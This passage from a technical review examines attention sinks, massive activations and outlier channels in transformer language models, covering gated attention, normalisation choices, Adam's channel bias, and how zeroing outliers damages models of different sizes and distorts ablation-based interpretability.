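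"Gated Attention for Large Language Models" reports tests of gates in dense models with 1.7 billion parameters and mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion, using up to 3.5 trillion training tokens. The gates reduced the average share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. They also lowered perplexity in a 15-billion-parameter model from 6.03 to 5.76. A version with a single gate value per head reached 5.79 with only 1.6 million extra parameters.

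Sun, Canziani and colleagues retrained their 7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, making one change at a time, to test which property of the gate matters. The table includes some of their other variants.

| Change to the model | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Gate per head, computed from the current token's state | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
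| Gate shared by all heads, computed the same way | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| Gate per head, the same for every input | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Extra RMSNorm on each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, with input normalisation only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh in place of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| MLP without a gate | 10.1 | 69.3% | 3,369 |
| Attention blocks in place of all MLPs | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |
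| Heads with 8 dimensions instead of 128 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |

A gate removes most sinks only if each head has its own gate and the gate's value depends on the current token. A fixed gate can weaken a head at every token, but it can't turn the head off at one token and on at the next. Sinks evidently give a standard model this token-by-token control, so a model with a suitable gate doesn't need them.

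### Normalisation, MLP design and head size

A standard transformer does not limit the size of the values a block writes into the residual stream, but an extra RMSNorm on the block's output does. A normalised vector with 4,096 channels cannot have an entry larger than √4096 = 64 before the learned gains are applied, so one block can no longer write a value in the thousands. The attention sinks remain, so heads must be using another signal to identify the first token.

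DynamicTanh goes further by replacing RMSNorm with a function that treats each channel separately:

$$\text{DyT}(x) = \gamma \tanh(\alpha x) + \beta$$

DynamicTanh replaces normalization with an elementwise function, so a huge value in one channel no longer shrinks the others and is much less useful to the model. It suppressed massive activations in all three studies that tried it, but they disagree about how much it harms performance. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found no harm at 7 billion parameters. Owen and colleagues measured a fall in average accuracy from 50.3% to 49.9% at 1 billion. In the 2-billion-parameter models of Qiu, Huang and colleagues, the loss rose by about 0.25 nats, and training failed at all but the lowest learning rate they tried.

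Different learning rates may explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. Qiu, Huang and colleagues trained their standard model at about 14 times the learning rate used by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, so they compared DynamicTanh with a model that benefited from a rate too high for DynamicTanh. Adding gates to both attention and DynamicTanh reduced the gap between the models to 0.018 nats.

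Massive activations also form without gated MLPs, even though a gated MLP's output can grow with the square of its input. Models with ungated MLPs had almost equally large activations, and models made only of attention blocks had some too. The MLP design matters more for how the activations form. Ordinary MLPs, gated or not, write most of the value in one step, whereas attention blocks build it up over many layers. A value built up gradually should be less fragile because no single weight produces most of it.

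Sinks were much more common in models with wider heads. With the combined width of the heads held constant, sinks formed in 11.0% of heads in a model with 512 heads of 8 dimensions, and in 52.1% in a model with 16 heads of 256 dimensions. Sun, Canziani and colleagues suggest that wide heads have more room to keep the sink's key apart from other keys. The effect of head width complicates comparisons between models of different sizes, because their heads often differ in width. For example, Pythia-1.0B has heads of 256 dimensions, while Pythia-1.4B has heads of 128.

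### Weaker gradients at the sink

V-scale, which Chen and colleagues used to weaken the gradients at the sink, multiplies each value vector $v$ by

$$\phi = \frac{r}{r + C}, \qquad r = \lVert v \rVert^2$$

where $C$ is a learned constant for each head. Sink tokens have short value vectors, so V-scale affects them most. If $r$ is a ninth of $C$, only 10% of the gradient at right angles to $v$ passes back, and 28% of the gradient along $v$. If $r$ is nine times $C$, the figures are 90% and 108%, so long vectors are almost unaffected.

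V-scale kept the sinks and weakened the massive activations at both 0.3 billion and 1 billion parameters. The larger model's average scores on standard tests were similar with and without V-scale, and its accuracy at retrieving one of several facts from a 2,048-token text rose from 65.0% to 71.6% with it.

The modified model also tolerated coarse rounding much better. When Chen and colleagues rounded weights and activations to 8 bits with one fixed scale per activation tensor, the standard model's retrieval accuracy fell almost to zero, while the V-scale model kept much of its ability. Rounding only the down-projections had nearly the same effect. A massive activation stretches a fixed scale so far that ordinary values round to zero. These results do not show how removing a weight would affect either model.

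### Why Adam favours particular channels

Apart from the learned gains in RMSNorm, nothing in a transformer's design distinguishes one direction in the residual stream from another, so rotating the stream and adjusting the matrices to match would not change the model's output. Outliers nevertheless occur in individual channels rather than in arbitrary directions.

The optimiser is the likely reason. Plain gradient descent would follow an equivalent path in rotated coordinates, but Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, would not. It divides each weight's update by the typical size of that weight's own gradient:

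$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta\,\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{v_i} + \epsilon}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $m_i$ is a running average of the gradient, and $v_i$ is a running average of its square. On the first step, a gradient of (3, 1) produces a step in the direction (1, 1). If we rotated the axes so that the same gradient lay along one of them, Adam would step exactly along the gradient. The choice of axes, which here are the channels, therefore affects what the model learns. McClendon and colleagues recount that Elhage and colleagues (2023) ruled out normalisation and limited numerical precision as causes and attributed the alignment to Adam.

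Adam also helps large channels survive weight decay. McClendon and colleagues measured how strongly the loss pushes the weights $w$ that write to a channel to keep growing:

$$G = \frac{-\langle w, g_w\rangle}{\lVert w\rVert^2}$$

where $g_w$ is the gradient at those weights. The channel's weights grow only if $G$ exceeds the decay coefficient. In Pythia, the raw gradients gave a $G$ of about 0.0001 for large channels, far below the coefficient of 0.01. But small, steady gradients also have a small $v_i$, so Adam's division amplifies them. With Adam's updates in place of the raw gradients, $G$ was above 0.01 for the large channels and near zero for random ones.

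This does not explain which large channels last, because channels that survived and channels that later collapsed had overlapping values of $G$. The largest channel in a 51-million-parameter model depended on the random seed, as in Pythia-410M, and the number of large channels varied between seeds from one to three. Two models with the same size and design could therefore differ in how many channels an experimenter must remove to destroy the sink.

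Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens with Muon, an optimiser that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole and avoids Adam's bias toward particular channels. They also gave RMSNorm one gain for all channels instead of one per channel, and added a learned projection after the token embeddings.

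The model's activations had an excess kurtosis of 0.04, compared with as much as 1,818.56 in standard models. Excess kurtosis measures how heavy a distribution's tails are and is zero for a normal distribution. With 4-bit rounding, the model averaged 35.7 on ten benchmarks, while a model trained with Adam averaged 26.5. This is strong evidence that outliers are avoidable at that size, but the result doesn't separate Muon's contribution from that of the other changes.

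Training can also penalise outliers directly. *TWEO* adds a term to the training loss that reduces the largest activations from over 10,000 to under 20.

### How weight decay sets the peak

McClendon and colleagues found that in their 51-million-parameter model, the peak $m$ of the largest activation is roughly proportional to $\lambda^{-1/2}$, where $\lambda$ is the weight decay strength. Quadrupling the decay therefore roughly halves the peak.

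A simple balance explains this exponent. Suppose the training signal pushes the activation up with a strength of $c/m$, so that each increase is worth less than the last, while decay pulls it down with a strength of $\lambda m$. Growth stops when the two are equal:

$$\frac{c}{m} = \lambda m \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = \sqrt{\frac{c}{\lambda}}$$

McClendon and colleagues inferred $c/m$ from the measured exponent, so the exponent does not independently test the model. They have better evidence that decay stops activations from growing in general. When they resumed training from a checkpoint near the peak with decay turned off, the median activation kept rising. With decay on, it fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% when the learning rate also fell.

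The later decline of the largest activation is harder to explain. At the usual setting, the length of the weights that write it kept growing, from 10.8 to 11.5, while the activation shrank, so the decline did not happen simply because weight decay made those weights smaller.

Shrinking the largest activations does not remove the dependence. If Llama-2-7B's two massive activations were half as large, normalisation would still shrink an ordinary entry of 0.2 to less than 0.01, and the heads would receive almost the same input as they do now. In the 51-million-parameter model, McClendon and colleagues zeroed the weights that write to the largest channel, and training restored it.

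### An outlier in a protected stream

Vemula (2026) tested another possible cause in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*. The residual stream serves both as working memory and as the place where the model's final answer accumulates, so a model may need massive activations to keep something stable in a stream that every layer can alter.

Vemula therefore gave models with 160 million and 290 million parameters two streams. Layers can write to and erase from a scratch stream $D$, but they can only add to a protected stream $C$, from which the model reads its output:

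$$C_\ell = C_{\ell-1} + c_\ell\,P(D_\ell)$$

Here $c_\ell$ is a gate and $P$ a learned map. If the hypothesis were right, $C$ should have no outlier.

An outlier still formed in $C$. In the 290-million-parameter model, the largest channel of $C$ was on average 7.0 times the median channel, compared with 28.3 times in a standard model. It was 3.4 times as large at the first token as at the average token, and a stronger penalty on writing to $C$ raised this ratio to 4.7. Vemula concludes that the outlier forms again because the models depend on it.

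A simpler possible explanation is that the protected stream, $C$, inherited the outlier from $D$. $C$ receives copies of $D$ through a map that starts as the identity, and the outlier is in channel 22 of both streams. The heads in $D$ still use the softmax and still need a sink, so the result does not conflict with the success of gates.

The outliers in this experiment also differ from those in Llama-2-7B. In the standard 290-million-parameter model, the largest channel was no larger at the first token than elsewhere, which makes it an outlier feature rather than a massive activation. The experiment therefore shows that a separate output stream does not remove outliers, but not that models need massive activations.

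### Are there fatal parts without massive activations?

The decisive experiment would be to train two models that differ only in a feature such as gated attention, then remove the same kinds of weights, neurons and channels from both and measure perplexity. None of these studies reports this experiment. Owen and colleagues zeroed massive activations in 17 released models but skipped OLMo-2-7B because it had no massive activations.

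Qiu, Huang and colleagues capped the activations of 2-billion-parameter models during training. A cap of 100 made training diverge in the standard model, but with gated attention, a cap of 10 raised the final loss by only 0.003 nats. A gated model therefore does not need massive activations to learn, though it might still depend heavily on some other part.

Gated models should withstand the loss of a single component better. Hundreds of heads can depend on the same massive activation, but each gate or learned sink logit belongs to one head, so removing it should directly disrupt only that head.

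However, an activation can be too small to count as massive and still dominate its token. In a token with 4,096 channels and ordinary values around 0.2, a single activation above about 13 contributes more to the root-mean-square than all the others combined. The largest activations in some of the retrained 7-billion-parameter models, which range from 186 to 520, could therefore still dominate their tokens.

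Outlier features are another candidate. In Qwen3-Next, which has gated attention, the largest activation is only 38.5, but channel 1572 is larger than the others at nearly every token. Qiu, Huang and colleagues found similar channels in gpt-oss and call them residual sinks. In one of their own models, the learned gain for such a channel was as low as 0.004, while most gains were close to 1. The channel itself therefore contributes little after normalisation, and its main effect is to shrink the other channels. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) argues that outliers present at all tokens are unrelated to first-token attention and need a separate remedy.

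Removing a channel like this would enlarge the rest of the vector at every token, not just the first. The damage can be catastrophic, as when Wang deleted the two largest channels in GPT-2 small.

Some remedies may only move the dependence to another component. Qiu, Huang and colleagues reduced outlier features by adding a learned scale for each channel before RMSNorm. One of these scales grew to 7.19, so the model amplified that channel with a parameter instead of storing a large activation. Removing that parameter might also be catastrophic.

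#### Models of about 7 billion parameters

Measurements by Owen and colleagues show that model size alone determines little of the damage. The table gives WikiText perplexity for models of similar size before and after the team zeroed the massive activations.

| Model | Before | After | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 0.00 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 1.00 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 3.24 |
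| OLMo-7B (July 2024 version) | 7.14 | 15,550 | 3.34 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 2.62 × 10⁷ | 6.72 |
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.76 × 10²⁴ | 23.63 |

The damage ranges from none to making the model far worse than uniform guessing. Setting the activations to their means was harmless in every model in the table.

OPT's result calls for some caution because Owen and colleagues changed the activations only at the layer where they first appear. OPT's activations build up over many layers, so later layers could have restored them. They also found that the damage tended to be worst in models where the activations rise within a few early layers and then stay level, though there were exceptions. This fits the idea that a model is most fragile when a single early block produces nearly all of the activation.

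Comparisons across model sizes also suggest that design affects whether outliers appear. *μnit Scaling* (2025) compares a standard training method with one adapted to 8-bit arithmetic at 1, 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. At every size, the standard models had outliers in the inputs to their blocks and the adapted models had none.

Massive activations therefore result from design and training, at least in models of up to about 15 billion parameters. Zeroing these activations ruins models such as Llama-2-7B, so this particular fragility can be avoided without changing the model's size. Size could still affect how much damage a standard model suffers.

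## How the damage changes with model size

Researchers often expect larger models to withstand damage better. They assume that small and large models have the same essential functions, that larger models spread each one over more parts, and that losing a single part therefore does less damage.

If $n$ parts carry a function and the model needs at least $k$ of them, it can lose $n-k$ and still work. Going from one part to four therefore makes a model more robust if any one of the four is enough, but more fragile if it needs all four. In Qin and colleagues' subset experiments, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B each had four critical neurons and could work with any one of them, so the larger model could lose no more of them than the smaller one.

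### BERT's outlier channels

The idea that size protects a model appears in early work on these failures. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a family of models that fill in masked words using the text on both sides. Each BERT layer ends with a normalisation step that multiplies every channel by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. In a few channels, the gain and bias were both far from the average in many layers. Kovaleva and colleagues set the gain and bias of these outlier channels to zero in every layer, so that every layer's output was zero in those channels, and measured the loss on masked words from WikiText.

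| Model | Layers | Outlier channels | Loss before | Worst channel disabled | All outlier channels disabled | Δ for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 4 | 2 | 2.26 | 2.44 | 2.93 | 0.29 |
| BERT-medium | 8 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.87 | 3.21 | 0.53 |
| BERT-base | 12 | 2 | 2.30 | 3.33 | 4.53 | 0.97 |
| BERT-large | 24 | 3 | 2.28 | 3.22 | 5.49 | 1.39 |
| RoBERTa | 12 | 2 | 1.99 | 5.23 | 7.85 | 2.54 |

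The damage from disabling all outlier channels grew with size across the four BERT models. The damage from the worst single channel rose and then levelled off at about 1 nat.

Depth may explain much of this trend, because the method disables each channel once per layer, 4 times in BERT-small and 24 times in BERT-large. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled BERT-base's two channels in only the last two layers, the loss rose to 2.67, compared with 4.53 when they disabled them in every layer.

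Training also matters. RoBERTa has almost the same design as BERT-base, but its developers trained it on about ten times as much text. Its loss rose by 5.86 nats, compared with 2.23 for BERT-base.

Disabling the same number of random channels added at most 0.04 nats in any of these models. Most channels are redundant, as expected, but the few outliers are not.

In GPT-2 large, with 770 million parameters, disabling one channel raised the loss only from 3.0 to 3.2. Kovaleva and colleagues suggested that the model was robust because it was much larger than the other models, but the tests also differed. They disabled two channels in models such as XLNet, whose loss rose from 5.2 to 8.4. In GPT-2 they zeroed only what the MLP blocks write to the channel, leaving in place what the attention blocks and the embedding add. Disabling six channels at once multiplied GPT-2's perplexity by more than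 300.

### The 6.7-billion-parameter threshold

The best-known claim about size comes from *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022), a paper on 8-bit rounding. It counted outlier features in ten models with 117 million to 13 billion parameters and reported a sudden shift between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters. The share of layers with outlier features rose from 65% to 100%, the share of affected tokens from 35% to 75%, and simple 8-bit rounding began to fail.

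The table shows six of the models. The last column gives the average size of the largest attention weight before and after Dettmers and colleagues zeroed the outlier features at the input to the attention block.

| Model | Outlier channels | Layers affected | Tokens affected | Largest attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta 125M | 2 | 25% | 22% | 32% → 24% |
| Meta 1.3B | 4 | 64% | 47% | 39% → 15% |
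| Meta 2.7B | 5 | 52% | 18% | 45% → 13% |
| GPT-J 6.0B | 6 | 62% | 28% | 55% → 10% |
| Meta 6.7B | 6 | 100% | 75% | 35% → 13% |
| Meta 13B | 7 | 100% | 73% | 37% → 16% |

The exact position of the threshold depends on comparing EleutherAI's GPT-J with Meta's 6.7-billion-parameter model, which differ in training data and design. Within Meta's series, the rise happens somewhere between 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters.

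Dettmers and colleagues concluded that size is only one of several factors behind the shift, including the amount and quality of training data. The spread of outliers looked gradual when they plotted it against perplexity instead of parameter count. The number of outlier channels also followed perplexity more closely than size. For example, GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters had two, while Meta's 1.3-billion-parameter model, which had lower perplexity, had four.

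Zeroing the outlier features raised perplexity by 600% to 1,000%, a Δ of 0.85 to 1.04. Zeroing the same number of random channels raised it by about 0.1%. These results don't show how the damage changes with model size, because the paper gives only a range, not a value for each model.

In the smallest GPT-2, zeroing a single outlier channel cut the largest attention weight from 45% to 19%, so attention can depend on one such channel in models far smaller than 6.7 billion parameters. In Meta's series, the largest weight fell by 8 percentage points in the 125-million-parameter model, 32 in the 2.7-billion model and 21 in the 13-billion model.

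#### Training choices at the same size

In *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023) tested whether size or training caused the problem. They trained models with the same design but different weight decay, dropout, gradient clipping (a limit on the size of gradients) and number formats.

In 6-billion-parameter models, 8-bit rounding lowered average performance by 1.36% with a weight decay of 0.001, but by only 0.09% with a weight decay of 0.1. Training a model of this size in the fp16 number format instead of bf16, which covers a wider range of values, made the rounding error at one attention input 6.9 times larger. With the best settings, Ahmadian and colleagues trained a 52-billion-parameter model whose performance changed by less than 0.3% after rounding. Rounding lowered the performance of Meta's OPT-66B by about 42% on a similar set of tests.

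This is strong evidence that size alone does not cause the problem, but size could still contribute. Ahmadian and colleagues began their experiments at 410 million parameters and moved to 6 billion because rounding did little harm to the small models. Perhaps poor training choices matter more in large models.

They also studied rounding rather than removal, so their results don't show whether the 52-billion-parameter model has channels it can't function without. Counting outliers would not have settled this, because the usual cut-off of 6 was too high to identify outlier features in any of the variants they examined, and looser cut-offs did not clearly predict which variants rounding would harm.

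*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) provides another counterexample to the threshold. A 7-billion-parameter model with a modified transformer block kept its peak kurtosis below 10 and matched the loss of the standard design.

### Do small models have the same functions?

Small models form attention sinks and unusually large activations, but these activations often don't meet the standard definition of a massive activation. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues, 2025) compared the largest activation with the median in nine Pythia models. The ratio was 83 at 14 million parameters, 2,350 at 1.4 billion and 3,200 at 12 billion. It rose steeply up to 1 billion parameters, levelled off, and rose again beyond 6 billion.

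Pythia-14M fails both parts of the usual test, but it has attention sinks and the same sharp spike in a few channels as the larger models.

A fixed threshold is misleading because an activation's effect on normalisation depends on the model's width. If one activation is $r$ times the median and dominates a token with $d$ channels, the token's root-mean-square is about $r/\sqrt{d}$ times the median.

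| Model | Width | Largest activation ÷ median | Approximate root-mean-square, in medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 128 | 83 | 7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,350 | 52 |
| Pythia-12B | 5,120 | 3,200 | 45 |

Normalisation therefore shrinks the sink token's ordinary channels about sevenfold in the smallest model and about fiftyfold in the other two. By this estimate, the effect is no stronger at 12 billion parameters than at 1.4 billion, although the ratio is higher. The calculation counts only the largest activation, so it probably understates the effect where several channels are large.

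A model with larger outliers at the first token also does not necessarily depend on them more. When Owen and colleagues zeroed the massive activations in GPT-2, perplexity rose only from 30.42 to 30.57.

We can therefore reasonably assume that sinks in standard designs serve these functions in both small and large models. The assumption is less safe for massive activations, because some models with 7 billion parameters don't have them.

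### Do larger models use more parts for each function?

The number of outlier channels rose from one to seven across the models that Dettmers and colleagues studied, but neither the number of super weights nor the size of critical neuron sets rises steadily with model size. In the name task, Gupta and colleagues found that Pythia-12B had more backup heads than smaller models but weaker repair.

The BERT results show that a small model can have spares too, and a higher count does not mean more of them. Disabling two outlier channels together did much more damage than the separate effects would suggest. In BERT-base, disabling them separately added 1.02 and 0.14 nats, while disabling both added 2.23, about twice the sum. In BERT-small, which has four layers, disabling the worst channel added 0.18 nats, so the two separate effects add up to at most 0.36, but disabling both added 0.67.

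Training can also concentrate a function in fewer channels without any change in model size. McClendon and colleagues ranked the channels at Pythia-410M's sink token by magnitude and calculated the ratio between each channel and the next. The largest of these ratios rose from about 1 early in training to about 17 at the end, as a few large channels separated from the rest. The ratio of the largest channel to the median had mostly settled by step 10,000 of 143,000.

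Across repeated training runs at 70 and 160 million parameters, the number of large channels that survived training had almost no correlation with the total attention the sink received. So two models can have equally strong sinks but different numbers of large channels supporting them.

Released models are hard to compare by size alone, because developers usually train newer and larger models on more text. If importance keeps concentrating in fewer channels as training continues, a larger model could have fewer important channels than a smaller one trained on less text.

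### Zeroing massive activations across model families

Owen and colleagues' zeroing experiments provide the broadest comparison. The table shows their WikiText results for four model families, with a BOS token before each text.

| Model | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 1.10 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 0.05 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 9.79 | 10.21 | 0.02 |
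| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172.25 | 1.40 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 0.00 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 1.00 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.07 | 6,249 | 2.84 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 3.40 |

No single trend with model size fits all four families. After ablation, the larger model did much better in Gemma-2 and Falcon, but somewhat worse in Llama-3.2. In Gemma-3, the smallest and largest models were almost unharmed, while the middle one collapsed.

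Some of these differences are less clear than they look. Falcon-7B barely reaches the threshold for a catastrophic ablation on WikiText and falls short on the other two text collections, with a Δ of 0.85 on web text and 0.88 on books. Ablation ruined both Llama models, so the gap between 2.84 and 3.40 is weak evidence of which is more fragile.

OLMo-2-7B is missing from the table because it has no massive activations to remove.

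#### The closest match in design and training

Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B are a better comparison than any pair in the table because Meta gave them the same design and head width and trained both on about 2 trillion tokens. The 13B model is deeper and wider.

Sun, Chen and colleagues measured a Δ of 3.07 for the 13B model without a BOS token, but their perplexity for the damaged 7B model was infinite. Owen and colleagues repeated the 7B experiment without a BOS token and found that perplexity rose from 5.12 to 8,115, a Δ of 3.20. The evaluation settings differed slightly, but nearly doubling the model's size evidently made little difference to the damage.

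After Subramanian and colleagues removed super weights, OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B also had nearly equal scores. But both scores had fallen close to the level of uniform guessing, so the measure could barely distinguish the models.

### What else differs between the models

#### The BOS token

In the Gemma-2 models, massive activations appear only at the BOS token, so leaving it out also eliminates them. Owen and colleagues measured perplexity without the token as a second test of each model. The last column repeats the results for zeroing.

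| Model | Perplexity with BOS | Perplexity without BOS | Δ from leaving out BOS | Δ from zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 57.14 | 0.85 | 1.10 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 122.60 | 1.28 | 0.05 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 9.79 | 11.67 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 8.47 | 0.09 | 1.40 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 14.35 | 0.42 | 0.00 |

The effect of model size reverses depending on the intervention. Zeroing Gemma-2-9B's massive activations is not catastrophic, but leaving out the BOS token is, and it damages the 9B model more than the 2B model. Among the Gemma-3 models, the 12B model is damaged least by zeroing and most by the missing token.

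Leaving out the token removes everything the model normally stores there, so later layers cannot use it. Zeroing, by contrast, changes a few numbers once, and later layers can still write to the same channels. Gemma-2-9B may therefore recover from the zeroing without having any substitute for the sink. Repeating the zeroing after every layer would test this.

The BOS token cannot explain every difference. When Owen and colleagues left it out and then zeroed the massive activations that remained, Gemma-3-4B still collapsed and Gemma-3-12B still did not. The Llama and Falcon results also changed little.

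#### Which activations the method removes

The experimenter uses a threshold of 1,000 times the median to choose which activations to zero, so the method can remove different amounts of a function from different models. The threshold selects up to four activations per text in Llama-2-7B and two in Llama-2-13B. Owen and colleagues found massive activations even at ordinary words such as "polished" and "cold" in Falcon-7B, Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B.

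Suppose a token has two large activations, at 1,100 and 900 times the median. The method zeroes only the first, so the second keeps the token's root-mean-square high. The model might then survive only because enough of the function remains. Owen and colleagues' main results don't include the number of activations removed from each model, so this remains a possible explanation for the models that survived.

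Activation size is no better at predicting the damage. Activations in the Gemma-3 models exceed 65,000, but zeroing these activations barely affected two of the three models.

#### Generation and normalisation

Δ falls from 23.63 in Gemma-7B to 0.05 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.00 in Gemma-3-12B, but these models belong to three generations as well as differing in size. Gemma-7B normalises only the input to each block, while the later two also normalise its output, which limits how much one block can add to the residual stream. This change is a more likely explanation for the drop in fragility than the few billion extra parameters.

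Output normalisation doesn't guarantee protection, because Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-3-4B have it and still collapsed. Owen and colleagues noticed that in several of these models the largest activation keeps growing from layer to layer. Gradual growth might let a model recover from a single early change, but it also occurred in both of the Gemma models that collapsed.

The Falcon models also come from different generations. Falcon-2-11B has 60 layers, compared with 32 in Falcon-7B. Its massive activations build up in several steps across the middle layers, whereas Falcon-7B's appear within a few early ones. The better result could therefore come from the later model's design or training. Falcon-2-11B is also slightly narrower, so its result can't be evidence that greater width provides redundancy.

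#### Training tokens and inherited weights

Google trained Gemma-2-2B on about 2 trillion tokens and Gemma-2-9B on about 8 trillion. It trained the 1B, 4B and 12B Gemma-3 models on about 2, 4 and 12 trillion. Training length rises with model size in both families, so these comparisons cannot separate the effects of the two.

Meta made Llama-3.2-1B and 3B by pruning Llama-3.1-8B and then training them further, with larger models as teachers. Both may have inherited their fragile parts from the 8B model, so their similar behaviour doesn't show what models of their sizes would develop if trained from scratch.

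### Evidence from the largest models

Massive activations persist at larger sizes. Sun, Chen and colleagues found them in Llama-2-70B and Llama-3-70B but did not zero them in either model. In Llama-2-70B, the activations reach values above 15,000 and occur at the first token, at delimiters and at some digits.

Llama-3.3-70B collapsed without its seven critical neurons, so 70 billion parameters are not enough to prevent a catastrophic ablation.

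Removing the super experts from DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, eliminated its mathematical ability but raised its perplexity only modestly. Large size or a mixture-of-experts design may reduce the damage that such removals do to ordinary predictions.

### An experiment that would isolate size

A controlled test of the effect of size would compare models with the same training data, tokenizer, optimiser, normalisation and head width. Sizes of 160 million, 400 million, 1 billion, 3 billion and 7 billion parameters would cover much of the range in which the existing results disagree. At one or two sizes, researchers could also train a deep, narrow model and a shallow, wide one to separate the effects of depth and width.

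"Matched tokens" can mean the same number of tokens for every model, which gives small models more tokens per parameter, or the same number of tokens per parameter, which trains large models on more tokens. Training itself concentrates the sink in fewer channels, so the experiment would need to compare the models both ways.

Each size would also need runs with several random seeds. With five runs per size, the standard error of the difference between two sizes is about 0.63 times the standard deviation between runs. If the standard deviation of Δ is 0.5, the standard error is about 0.32, so a difference of 0.3 between two sizes could easily be due to chance.

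Researchers could select the channels in every model by their share of the sink token's squared length instead of using an absolute threshold. They could then zero each of the 15 non-empty subsets of the top four channels. This would show how many channels the model can lose and how much more damage removing several together does than removing one. If the function uses more than four channels, a larger search would be needed.

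Researchers should zero each subset only at the layer where the activations appear, and in a separate run zero it after every layer so that later blocks can't rebuild it. Replacing the activations with their mean (mean-ablation) would show how much of the damage comes from zero being an unusual value. Researchers should then run the same series of removals on the weights and neurons that write to these channels.

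A bounded reference point would make the damage easier to compare across models:

$$F = \frac{L_{\text{after}} - L_{\text{before}}}{\ln V - L_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $L$ is the loss in nats and $V$ is the vocabulary size. An $F$ of 0 means no added loss, 1 means that the model predicts as badly as uniform guessing, and anything above 1 means that it puts high probability on wrong tokens. Zeroing massive activations gives an $F$ of 0.84 in Llama-2-7B and 0.80 in Llama-2-13B. In Llama-3.2, it gives 0.68 at 1B and 0.80 at 3B.

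If larger models are more redundant, they should be able to lose more channels without serious damage, and the worst single removal should do less damage. If the number of channels a model can lose doesn't change with size but varies between seeds, chance in training would be a better explanation than size.

Part of this experiment needs no new training, because ten runs of each small Pythia model, up to 410 million parameters, are already available, along with single runs of larger ones, up to 12 billion. Applying the same removals to all of them would show whether the large models fall outside the normal variation between small ones.

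## How outliers distort ablation-based interpretability

Much interpretability research infers that component X computes behaviour Y if removing X harms Y. Attention sinks and massive activations undermine this inference because nearly everything a model does depends on them. It is no safer to infer that X does not compute Y because removing X leaves Y intact, since redundancy and self-repair can make up for the loss of X.

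### The "core linguistic region" of Llama-2

In *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) looked for a part of Llama-2 comparable to the areas of the human brain where damage impairs language. They reported that about 1% of the model's weights form a region for linguistic competence. To find it, they trained the model further on six languages and selected the weights that changed least. Perturbing 3% of the 7B model's weights, selected in the same way, raised perplexity above 25,000 in all 30 languages they tested.

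In a later paper, *Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models* (2024), the same team (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues) selected weights differently. They scored each weight by multiplying it by its gradient, which estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. Zeroing the highest-scoring 3% raised perplexity above 40,000 in each of 11 languages, while zeroing a random 3% raised it only slightly (e.g. from 6.8 to 7.9 in Arabic).

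In Llama-2-13B, perturbing channel 2100 or channel 4743 did far more damage than perturbing any other channel. Sun, Chen and colleagues found the model's massive activations in the same two channels. At least part of the "linguistic region" therefore provides a constant signal that the model needs for any text.

Zhang and colleagues considered this objection and repeated the removals without changing the two outlier channels. The table shows Llama-2-13B's perplexity, which is normally about 5.9.

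| Weights removed | Dimensions removed | Outliers included | Outliers spared |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP matrices | 3 | 33,996 | 6.7 |
| MLP matrices | 10 | 524,868 | 45.4 |
| Attention matrices and down-projections | 3 | 37,344 | 77.5 |
| Attention matrices and down-projections | 10 | 62,580 | 513,998 |

In the MLP matrices, the two outlier channels account for nearly all the damage. But removing ten other dimensions from the attention matrices and down-projections together does just as much damage, so Zhang and colleagues are right that the outliers don't fully explain it.

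A language model can only produce text, so any total breakdown will look like a loss of language in all 30 languages, whether or not the region is linguistic.

Another of their experiments suggests that knowledge of the languages survived. After zeroing the top 1% of weights in Llama-2-7B, they trained the damaged model on Chinese text. The damage had raised English perplexity to 4.2 million, but only 2,000 Chinese samples brought it down to 14.4, close to the 14.0 of a model that had lost only unimportant weights. So little Chinese text can't have taught the model English. Most of its English must have been intact in the other weights, but unusable until training repaired the zeroed ones. When the team kept the zeroed weights at zero during training, English perplexity was still 5,302 after 200,000 samples.

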